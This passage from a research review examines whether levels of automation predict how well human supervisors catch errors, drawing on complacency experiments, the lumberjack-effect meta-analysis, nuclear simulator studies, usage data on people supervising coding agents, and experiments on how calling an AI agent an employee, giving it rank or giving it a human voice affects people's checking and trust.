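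The software pilot in the drone crew shows that an agent can have a human-like ability and still coordinate poorly. It could exchange messages in a restricted form of English, but it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work at each target. They also gradually adopted the pilot's way of working, until coordination deteriorated across the whole crew. Making the pilot friendlier would not have solved this problem, but having it send its altitude before the photographer asked would have, even if its messages stayed mechanical.

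Working out what people intend is the hardest item to classify. Humans use a *theory of mind*, attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The committee thinks animals have something more like a *theory of behaviour*, in which they learn what a person's actions usually lead to in a given situation. An agent with a theory of behaviour could learn that the photographer always asks for the altitude just before a target, and send it early. But it might fail if the photographer had missed a change of route and was preparing for the wrong target, because to help, it would have to work out that the photographer believed something false.

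That is a human-like skill in a fairly strong sense, and supporters of the fourth view are right that a good teammate may need it. But the skill doesn't require a human-like appearance or manner. The agent might infer the mistake from a record of which messages the photographer had opened, and correct it with one line of text. The committee doesn't know how far a team can get with an agent that has only a theory of behaviour, and lists this as a research gap. It also doubts that an agent could soon know its teammates as well as basketball players know each other, including how each one varies from day to day.

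The committee allows two possible exceptions to its advice against copying people. An agent that stands in for a missing crew member during training has to behave like the person it replaces, or the trainees will prepare for a team that differs from their real one. Social robots that take on caring roles may also need to copy some of what a human carer does.

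## Do levels of automation predict how supervisors perform?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens told designers to choose a level of automation by asking how it would affect the supervisor. This advice works only if the level predicts how well the supervisor will perform, and researchers still disagree about whether it does.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in chemical plants and other process industries before the model was proposed, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noticed that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks. These are usually monitoring the automatic controls and taking over when the controls can't handle a situation, and people get worse at both if they no longer do the work themselves.

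An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may lose this skill and be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge argues that an operator who has to take over needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, because something unusual has probably gone wrong.

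Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the designers may have installed the computer because they thought human judgement wasn't good enough.

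Bainbridge suggested giving operators time at the manual controls in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also suggested building automation that fails obviously. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

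All of this explains why a supervisor might fail, but it doesn't predict how much worse a supervisor will do at level seven than at level four.

### Complacency and automation bias

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people perform three tasks on a simple flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges and dealt with malfunctions. If the system missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and fix it. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

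People detected about 82% of the malfunctions that the system missed when its reliability alternated, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after around 20 minutes, which suggests that people learned to leave the gauges to a system that behaved consistently. In a second experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the malfunctions, and varying the system's reliability made no difference.

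The system did the same job at the same level of automation in every condition, but detection ranged from about a third to nearly all, depending on how steadily the system performed and how much else people had to do. A designer who knew only the level of automation could not have predicted these differences.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied automation bias, a problem related to complacency, in which people use a machine's advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence. Students flew a simulated mission with or without an aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right. When the aid did not flag an event, people who had it responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call missing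 the event an error of omission and following the wrong instruction an error of commission.

### The lumberjack effect

These experiments mostly compared people with and without automation, or with more and less reliable automation. To find out whether the *amount* of automation matters, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey did a meta-analysis in 2014 of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

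They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, giving manual work rank zero and counting each extra stage covered as more automation. They had no way to rank a system that was strong at an early stage against one that was weak at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

They then ranked the results, counting only statistically significant differences, and used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. For example, if an experiment compared three degrees of automation, and people performed significantly better with the highest but equally well with the other two, tau would be about +0.82. It would be +1 only if each increase in automation significantly improved performance.

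| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 no worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |

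Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. More automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it stops. The evidence that it helps is strong. The evidence that it leaves people worse off comes from nine experiments, four of which did not show the effect. The average effect on workload just missed the usual threshold for significance.

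The scoring also treats a huge difference the same as a barely significant one, and counts an experiment too small to detect anything as showing no effect. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The averages therefore measure how consistently performance rises or falls with automation, not how many more faults a supervisor will miss.

"Breaks down" in the second row also has a narrow meaning, covering only cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the job by hand. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the situation awareness row partly measures mistakes.

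### Where supervision seems to get worse

The most useful claim for a designer is that routine performance improves, but performance after a breakdown worsens, when automation crosses the boundary from analysing information to selecting a decision (the second and third stages of the 2000 model). In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves remember the situation better and so are readier to take over.

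The −0.90 is weak support for a general rule, despite its size, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Juliane Reichenbach ran both. The explanation is still plausible.

If the boundary is real, it poses a problem for the 2000 model. Parasuraman and colleagues would let software suggest a preferred option for a risky decision as long as a person makes the choice, but the meta-analysis treats a recommendation as third-stage automation. An air traffic controller who receives a suggested route is therefore already on the wrong side of the boundary. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make a similar argument about current AI in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think systems meant to support a decision often automate it by accident, because people end up supervising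 the machine's analysis instead of doing their own.

The meta-analysis also gives reason to doubt that a medium level of automation is safe, because each step up seemed to add some risk when the supervisor had to take over. Designers would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### What happened in nuclear control rooms

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Skraaning works on the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. They argue that results from people with a few hours' training may not apply to a control room.

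Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). They found little sign of the expected trade-off in any of the four, but the studies differ a good deal in what they can show.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the process and picked out 17 probable cases for closer study. They concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred. The experiment varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, but not the level of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

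The first of two experiments on computerised procedures, which guide operators through a sequence of steps, varied the level of automation. More automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the system.

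The best test is the second procedure experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a simulator of a whole plant. Each crew used four versions of the procedures, one manual and three with increasing automation. The crew tested a set of pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step, and the crew had to notice the problem and close a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. The fault caused trouble again during a later disturbance and an emergency shutdown.

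Crews with more automation were no slower to respond and performed no worse. Their workload did not change, and their situation awareness improved. But operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

### Does the nuclear study refute the effect?

In a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object mainly that the valve failed while the automation kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system disappears or gives bad advice. If the system keeps working, more automation might well help people deal with a broken valve.

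Skraaning and Jamieson give a reasonable answer in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They use three aviation incidents to argue that this definition of failure is too narrow. Real automation often goes wrong because a sensor is faulty or because it meets a situation its designers hadn't planned for. The crew in the simulator had to step in when the automation could go no further, but they could see that it had stopped, as Bainbridge recommended. The participants in the 1993 experiment had to notice a malfunction with nothing to alert them to it. The crew's good performance is therefore weak evidence of how well people detect malfunctions without an alert.

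The finding on situation awareness is less convincing than it looks because awareness was measured indirectly. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The objection is sound, although their meta-analysis also accepted some very indirect measures of situation awareness.

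They also object that eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had good statistical power and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This answers the objection for effects of a fair size, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, which could matter in a nuclear plant.

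The remaining objections are that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' complaints and did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The second is hard to answer because testing for a trade-off requires measuring both. Their 2018 tables list this experiment's result under routine performance, while the 2020 paper treats it as performance after a failure. The experiment was not designed to separate the two, since they could classify the same result as either.

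The complaints are harder to interpret. Operators may dislike a system that works well just because it is unfamiliar. Or they may have noticed that they understood less, which didn't show up in the test because the only kind of fault it included was too easy.

Even experienced professionals seem to perform worse when automation fails. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 experiment tested airline pilots in a simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Onnasch and colleagues cite it as a case where automation helped in routine use but made performance worse when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of professional studies includes the experiment but shows only the routine benefit, because the meta-analysis had no score from it for performance after the automation failed completely.

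The two sides have measured somewhat different things. The meta-analysis shows a tendency, mostly among novices, but doesn't let a designer predict its size in a particular workplace. The nuclear experiment shows that the tendency is not universal, since trained crews handled one visible fault equally well with any amount of automation. It provides little evidence about whether those crews would have caught a procedure with an instruction to open the wrong valve. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the question open for real workplaces.

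Studies may disagree partly because some people had other tasks to do while supervising. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that automation reduced drivers' situation awareness when they took up other tasks. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can choose to look away. The review's finding fits the 1993 result for people who had only gauges to watch. It fits the 2014 meta-analysis less well, since the four single-task experiments in that analysis showed no clear difference from the rest. Later driving research is also mixed, with some studies finding many more glances away from the road under partial automation and others not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

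Displays may also affect how supervisors perform. According to slides on the lumberjack effect hosted by NASA, designers can reduce the problems by making the automation's workings easy to see. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it had too few studies to rule one out. If such displays do help, supervisors of two systems at the same level of automation could perform very differently, as people who design for interdependence would expect.

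### Is level the wrong thing to measure?

Some researchers think that better experiments won't settle the matter because the concept of levels of automation is faulty. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised what they called the substitution myth, the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. Automating a task gives people new work, such as setting up the machine, interpreting its behaviour and noticing when its assessment of the situation is wrong. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines would work together, whereas a scale of levels describes only how much of the work each does.

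The 2000 model avoids the crudest form of this mistake, since its primary criteria are effects on the person. But designers who follow its procedure predict those effects from the stage and level of automation, and the complacency experiments show that the effects also depend on many other things.

In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods listed seven "deadly myths" about autonomous systems. One is that autonomy is a single quantity. They separate a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom to act without outside control. An unsupervised robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has plenty of freedom but can still get stuck under the sofa. Another myth is that levels of autonomy give engineers a scientific basis for planning what to build. A third is that a fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.

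One of the Halden studies shows how hard it can be to assign a level of automation. In 1998 researchers had two process experts and a nuclear engineer sort six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from the simulator's records. They counted how many automatic controllers, interlocks and other devices operated, for how long, and how often people took over from them manually. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. A single number may work for a laboratory task with one automated function, but a power plant has many such functions, each with its own arrangement.

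Several airlines had a similar experience, according to a 2013 report to the FAA quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning. They gave their pilots strict definitions of levels of automation but later dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but the levels were supposed to help the people in that room.

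David Kaber, who had developed a set of levels with the situation-awareness researcher Mica Endsley, responded to the criticism in a 2018 article. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, and that descriptions of levels are little use for design unless they can be connected to performance. But he still thought the levels were useful and that researchers had no better alternative. He proposed finer distinctions and more realistic experiments.

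The journal printed several replies, including one by Sheridan. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that changes to the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley defended the level of automation as a key part of designing autonomous systems. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich wanted to replace levels with an analysis of interdependence, as coactive design does.

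Jamieson and Skraaning saw no reason to expect that finer levels would predict performance better, given that research on dividing work between people and machines had already gone on for 65 years. They borrowed Sheridan's comparison of the designer to a bridge builder, who starts from intuition and turns to objective tools later. They also listed questions from their own work on nuclear plants that the levels had not helped with. One was whether operators should deal with many automated agents separately or through one agent that represents them all. Another was whether one member of the crew should talk to the agents or everyone should.

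These questions apply to a company that runs dozens of software agents, and choosing a level of automation doesn't answer them. The levels are still useful for telling users how an agent will behave, for example "The agent acts unless you object within a minute." But designers make a mistake when they treat that description as a forecast of how carefully the user will watch.

### People supervising software agents

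Data on people supervising software agents are now available on a scale that was impossible when Bainbridge wrote. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which puts it at about level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can also let it act without asking, which is more like level seven, and then they watch and interrupt if necessary.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move up the scale with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often. The rate rose from about 5% of turns among people with ten or so sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one request and the work that follows it.)

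Complacency would explain the first trend but apparently not the second. Experienced users may have changed how they supervise, reading fewer permission requests and watching the work as a whole, which could be an improvement. Bainbridge described a study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Someone who has to approve every file an agent opens may have the same problem.

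The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is only four percentage points higher, though that is nearly double. Neither comparison measures how well people supervise, because nobody counted the occasions when they should have interrupted. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be doing an excellent job if the agent needs stopping in 10% of them, but misses at least 70% of the problems if it needs stopping in 30%. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

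No one assigned these users to a level of automation, either. Anthropic notes that some of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who trust the agent may have good reason to, perhaps because they have thorough automatic tests. Anthropic could follow users through whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product, and it could see only separate actions by the agents that other companies build on its models.

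Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and attributed its decisions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write. When the agent made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per request, compared with about eight when the user kept control of the details.

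In the terms of the 2000 model, these agents have crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions, so the meta-analysis would predict that their supervisors have trouble when they fail. The closest evidence comes from sessions that ran into errors or failed tests. The record could confirm success in 15% of those sessions for users whom the rating model rated as experts in the task, and in 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

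That agrees with Bainbridge's claim that rescuing an automated process takes more skill than average. But the comparison is partly circular, because the model rated each user's expertise from the same session, using, among other things, whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. People who are good at rescuing a session would tend to be rated as experts for that reason alone. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

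The study also can't show whether the experts will keep their skills. Many of them presumably learned to program before agents wrote most of the code, just as Bainbridge's operators had once run their plants by hand. Seven months of sessions can't show what happens to people who never had that practice. The study has no record of whether the code worked once people used it, so code with an error that both the user and the tests missed would count as a success.

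The usage data show how much control people hand over and, to some extent, who benefits. They therefore don't test the older predictions about complacency and the lumberjack effect, which concern the errors people miss and how they cope without the machine. An experimenter could measure both by giving similar programmers the same project, some with an agent that only explains the code, some with one that asks permission for each change, and some with one that runs freely. The experimenter would plant faults in the agent's work and count how many each group found, then take the agent away and time the repairs. Within each group, varying how clearly the agent displayed its work would show whether the level of automation or the display made more difference.

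## Does presenting an agent as a colleague weaken oversight?

An organisation can change how people think of an agent without changing its software, by giving it a first name, calling it a colleague and listing it among the staff. Supporters of the third view worry that people will then feel less responsible for the agent's mistakes and check it less.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this on managers in human resources and finance. In a first survey of 1,261 of them, 31% said that their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their firm lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The paper's imaginary example of such an agent, Heath Ledger, has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay them. A human manager has to sign off before any money leaves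 the firm, but how well this protects the firm depends on how carefully the manager reads the recommendation.

### Identical documents, three authors

About a week after the survey, in January 2026, the managers reviewed five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions, finance managers got budget documents, and both had 20 minutes to flag the errors. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups. They told the first group that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, the second that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, and the third that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager. The documents were the same in every group. Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check and entered the analysis.

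The main measure of review quality, F1, combines two others. *Recall* is the share of the errors that a manager flagged, and *precision* is the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of documents contains 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Recall is 0.35, precision is 0.70 and F1 is about 0.47. A manager can't get a high F1 score by flagging nearly everything, because precision would fall sharply.

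The managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents, and divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leaders. The table compares the AI employee label with the AI tool label.

| Outcome | All managers: tool label | Change with employee label | Firms with agents on a chart: tool label | Change with employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
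| F1 | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.004 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all 813 managers, none of these changes was significant at the 5% level. The label seemed to affect only managers whose firms already listed agents on a chart. With the label, they reviewed the documents less accurately, asked for more help and shifted some responsibility from themselves to the AI.

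These figures come from a March 2026 draft. Wiles and colleagues published a new version in July. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports two of the new version's main numbers, the 23% of managers and the 16% fall in accuracy (a drop of 0.07 from 0.44), and both are unchanged.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes the fall as 18% fewer errors found, which is closer to the fall in recall. The article is based on the same study of more than 1,200 managers, so a reader could easily mistake 18% for the average effect, which was about zero.

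Wiles explained the result to Dunham using the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet normally thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who has started calling the spreadsheet Steve may decide that Steve made it. Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's firm has an agent named Kevin, and that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

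### How much weight the subgroup can bear

A result that appears only in a subgroup is weaker evidence than one that appears in the whole sample, for several reasons.

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on a chart, the group has only about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the employee label's effect on F1 was 0.084 lower in these firms than in the others. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.16 to −0.01, so the true difference could be large or negligible.

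Researchers who test enough subgroups will also find a significant result by chance. The paper reports how the label's effect on four main outcomes varied with four characteristics (agents on a chart, daily use of AI, the technology industry and firm size), which makes 16 comparisons. If the label had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be 56%.

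Researchers can guard against this by naming the subgroup in advance. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups. Whether a firm lists agents on its organization chart is not one of those characteristics. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned from the start to analyze these firms separately.

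Still, chance would not usually produce such a consistent pattern. The difference in requests for review was significant at the 1% level and the difference in F1 at the 5% level, although the shifts in responsibility reached only the 10% level. The researchers also had a reason to expect the pattern, since "AI employee" means little in a firm that has none. The null result for the whole sample could hide a real effect, because about a quarter of the managers in the tool group later failed to say correctly who had drafted the documents, and such confusion makes any real difference between labels look smaller. The subgroup finding is a good reason to run the experiment again with several hundred managers from firms that have AI employees.

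Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't show that putting an agent on an organization chart makes managers careless. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but firms chose whether to list their agents. Those that did were larger, and their managers were more junior and used AI more. The researchers did not find the same pattern for firm size, daily AI use or the technology industry. This counts against the most obvious alternative explanations, but some other difference between the firms could still be responsible.

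The check on firm size also showed that in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the employee label moved about six points of responsibility from the manager to the AI but did not change accuracy, so managers can apparently blame an agent more and still check it just as well.

### The label came with a story

The two descriptions of the AI differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started" using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. Those in the employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, had joined their team six months ago, reported to them and appeared on their department's chart.

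A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than a system that has been on the team for six months, whatever either is called. The story also made the manager the author in one case and the supervisor in the other, which would itself suggest some shift in responsibility. The experiment changed the name, the reporting line, the length of service and the account of who did the drafting all at once, so it can't separate their effects.

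The human employee, Alex, was included to test whether any subordinate would have the same effect. Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers did not review Alex's work less accurately than the tool's, which counts against length of service as the whole explanation. Krass and Dunham both report that managers were most careful with the human's work, but in the March figures, average F1 for the whole sample was practically the same for the human and the tool. The paper's formal comparison of the AI employee with the human one is not a second piece of evidence, because it repeats the same regression with a different baseline and gets the same −0.084.

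### Did managers pass the job on?

Wiles sees the extra requests for review as a way of shifting responsibility to others, and told Dunham that the managers were "kicking it down the road". A more charitable explanation is possible because of how the experiment rewarded requests.

When asking for a second review carried no penalty, 98% of managers in the tool group asked for one. The researchers therefore changed the incentives so that managers who asked gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Since the average manager found about 41%, most should have asked. In firms that list agents on their organization chart, labeling the agent an employee made managers' decisions about asking match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points. Part of that improvement is automatic, because most managers needed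 help and more of them asked, but a poor reviewer who knows they need help is still less dangerous than one who signs off without it.

A rough calculation of the possible effect on the finished documents uses the subgroup's figures and two assumptions. The first is that a second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, the same share the first reviewer found under the tool label. The second is that managers who ask for help have missed as many errors as those who don't.

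| | First reviewer finds | Managers who ask for a second review | Errors found in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool label | 37% | 50% | 49% |
| Employee label | 30% | 72% | 49% |
| Employee label, and it affects the second reviewer too | 30% | 72% | 45% |

In the second row, the extra reviews make up for the weaker first review, though the firm needs 22 more reviews per 100 managers. In the third row they don't, because the second reviewer also thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague. The experiment had no second reviewer, so nobody knows which row is more accurate. The risk to a firm would be greatest if the next reviewer assumed that the manager had already checked.

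The employee label had few benefits. It had no significant effect on how much managers wanted to adopt AI, how willing they were to spend time learning about it or how worried they were about their own jobs. It did raise the share who felt comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%.

### Feeling like a team and performing like one

Teamwork involves more than checking, and a label that makes managers check an agent's work less carefully might also make people more willing to cooperate with it. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017) reports two experiments on this, and Walliser and three colleagues published on the same subject in 2019.

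The first experiment compared people who regarded their partner as a teammate with people who regarded it as a tool. The partner was either a person or an autonomous agent. The teammate group felt better about the partnership and behaved more like team members, but the two groups did not differ significantly in performance.

In the second experiment, participants set goals with their partner and clarified who would do what before starting the task. This team building improved feelings, behaviour and performance.

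A participant who hears the word "teammate" learns nothing about the job, whereas one who has agreed on goals and roles knows what the partner will do and what it needs. Klein and colleagues wanted people and agents to exchange this kind of information. An agent could supply it without a name or a persona, by opening each project with a short list of goals and responsibilities for the user to correct. However, the exercise may have worked by making people think about the task before they started, in which case they might have gained as much from doing it alone.

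People can also feel part of a team without any label. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, the same 94 participants worked with an agent that had no autonomy, partial autonomy or high autonomy. When the agent had partial autonomy rather than none, participants felt more interdependent with it, saw its role as more distinct from theirs, identified more with the team and were more inclined to call the agent a team member. Raising autonomy from partial to high made no further difference. The participants' comments suggested that, beyond partial autonomy, collaboration, communication and human-like cues mattered more.

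An agent that does part of a job by itself may come to seem like a colleague, even if a firm calls it a tool to keep people vigilant. That feeling may or may not make people check the agent's work less. Neither Walliser nor Müller and colleagues set out to measure how many of an agent's mistakes people catch.

### Rank and appearance

Putting an agent on an organisation chart gives it a rank as well as a place in the team. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024), 31 people guided aircraft past enemy fire to a landing strip, with advice from an agent, in missions of up to 40 seconds. Each person held a two-star rank and worked with six agents. Three agents had human faces and spoke a greeting, while the other three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each group of three had a one-star, a two-star and a three-star agent. All six agents made mistakes at the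 same rate.

The researchers counted an accepted recommendation as trust. The odds of acceptance for machine-like agents were about two-thirds of those for human-like ones. The odds for low-ranking agents were about 1.56 times those for high-ranking ones. After each mission, participants rated how much the agent was to blame on a seven-point scale. They blamed the three-star human-like agent about 0.6 points more than the one-star version, and on hard missions the gap grew to about 0.9.

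Older experiments with robots had similar results on blame. Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more, and felt less responsible themselves, when it was their supervisor than when it was a peer or a subordinate. This is compatible with the result for ALEX-3, which was also a subordinate, because Wiles and colleagues compared a subordinate with a tool, while the robot studies compared a subordinate with a boss. If both findings hold, a firm that wants people to take responsibility should avoid giving an agent a senior title, and it might be even better to give it no title.

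However, the evidence on rank is shaky. When the researchers asked participants whether each agent had been a leader or a follower, the agent's number of stars made no difference to their answers. The participants may not have taken the ranks seriously, and the researchers advise caution about every finding on rank. In their statistics on trust, they also appear to have treated some 8,000 decisions from only 31 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

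More acceptance isn't necessarily worse oversight. Participants accepted only about 21% of the recommendations, although the agents were wrong in only about one case in ten. They may sometimes have followed the advice by taking manual control, which the researchers counted as distrust. But if people were ignoring good advice, a face that made them accept more of it might have helped. Trusting six equally reliable advisers to different degrees is hard to defend. However, an earlier experiment with the same simulation found no significant effect of human-likeness on trust.

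Even the general word for a machine may affect blame. In a study by Malle and colleagues that the 2024 paper describes, people read about a human pilot, an "AI agent" or an "autonomous drone" deciding on a military drone strike. About 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI agent, compared with 51% for the drone.

### Voice and personality

Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023), in *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, varied an agent's voice and its usefulness separately, so the effects of the two can be compared. Twenty teams of three or four people had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle. An agent called the AI Puzzle Master joined their video call and gave six clues at fixed times. Half of the teams received correct clues, and the other half received misleading ones. The agent spoke in either an actor's voice or an obviously computer-generated one.

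After 30 minutes, teams with good clues had reached 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones. The agent's voice did not significantly affect teams' progress, how intelligent the agent seemed or how much people trusted it. On a trust scale with a range of 24 points, good clues raised trust by about 16 points when the voice was robotic and about 12 when it was human. By the end of the 40 minutes, the clues no longer had a significant effect on performance, and several teams with a misleading agent made quick progress once they realised it was misleading them.

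Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a human-like feature protects a bad agent. The human voice did not significantly protect the misleading Puzzle Master, unlike the avatars in the experiments by de Visser and colleagues. But the avatars' advice started well and got worse, whereas the Puzzle Master was misleading from its first clue and so had no good record that might lead people to forgive it.

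With only five teams for each combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of a human voice on progress after 30 minutes was a loss of 0.2 milestones, but the data fit anything from a loss of about 1.3 to a gain of about 0.9. The Puzzle Master also could not answer questions, so teams had little chance to build a relationship with it.

The voice did affect how human the agent seemed, but the effect depended on the quality of the clues. Good clues made the agent with a robotic voice seem more human and the one with a human voice seem less human. Westby and colleagues suggest that because the puzzle was so hard, people expected anyone who sounded human to struggle with it too. Adding a human voice to a very capable agent may therefore not make people experience it as human.

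Harang Ju and Sinan Aral varied personality instead, in an experiment published in PNAS in 2026. People made advertisements with AI agents prompted to show different personality traits. How well a trait worked depended partly on the human partner's personality, which suggests that no single persona will suit a whole workforce. Ju and Aral studied teamwork and the quality of the advertisements, but an agreeable agent might be a pleasant partner for that work and still make people reluctant to point out its errors.

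### What people call the agent

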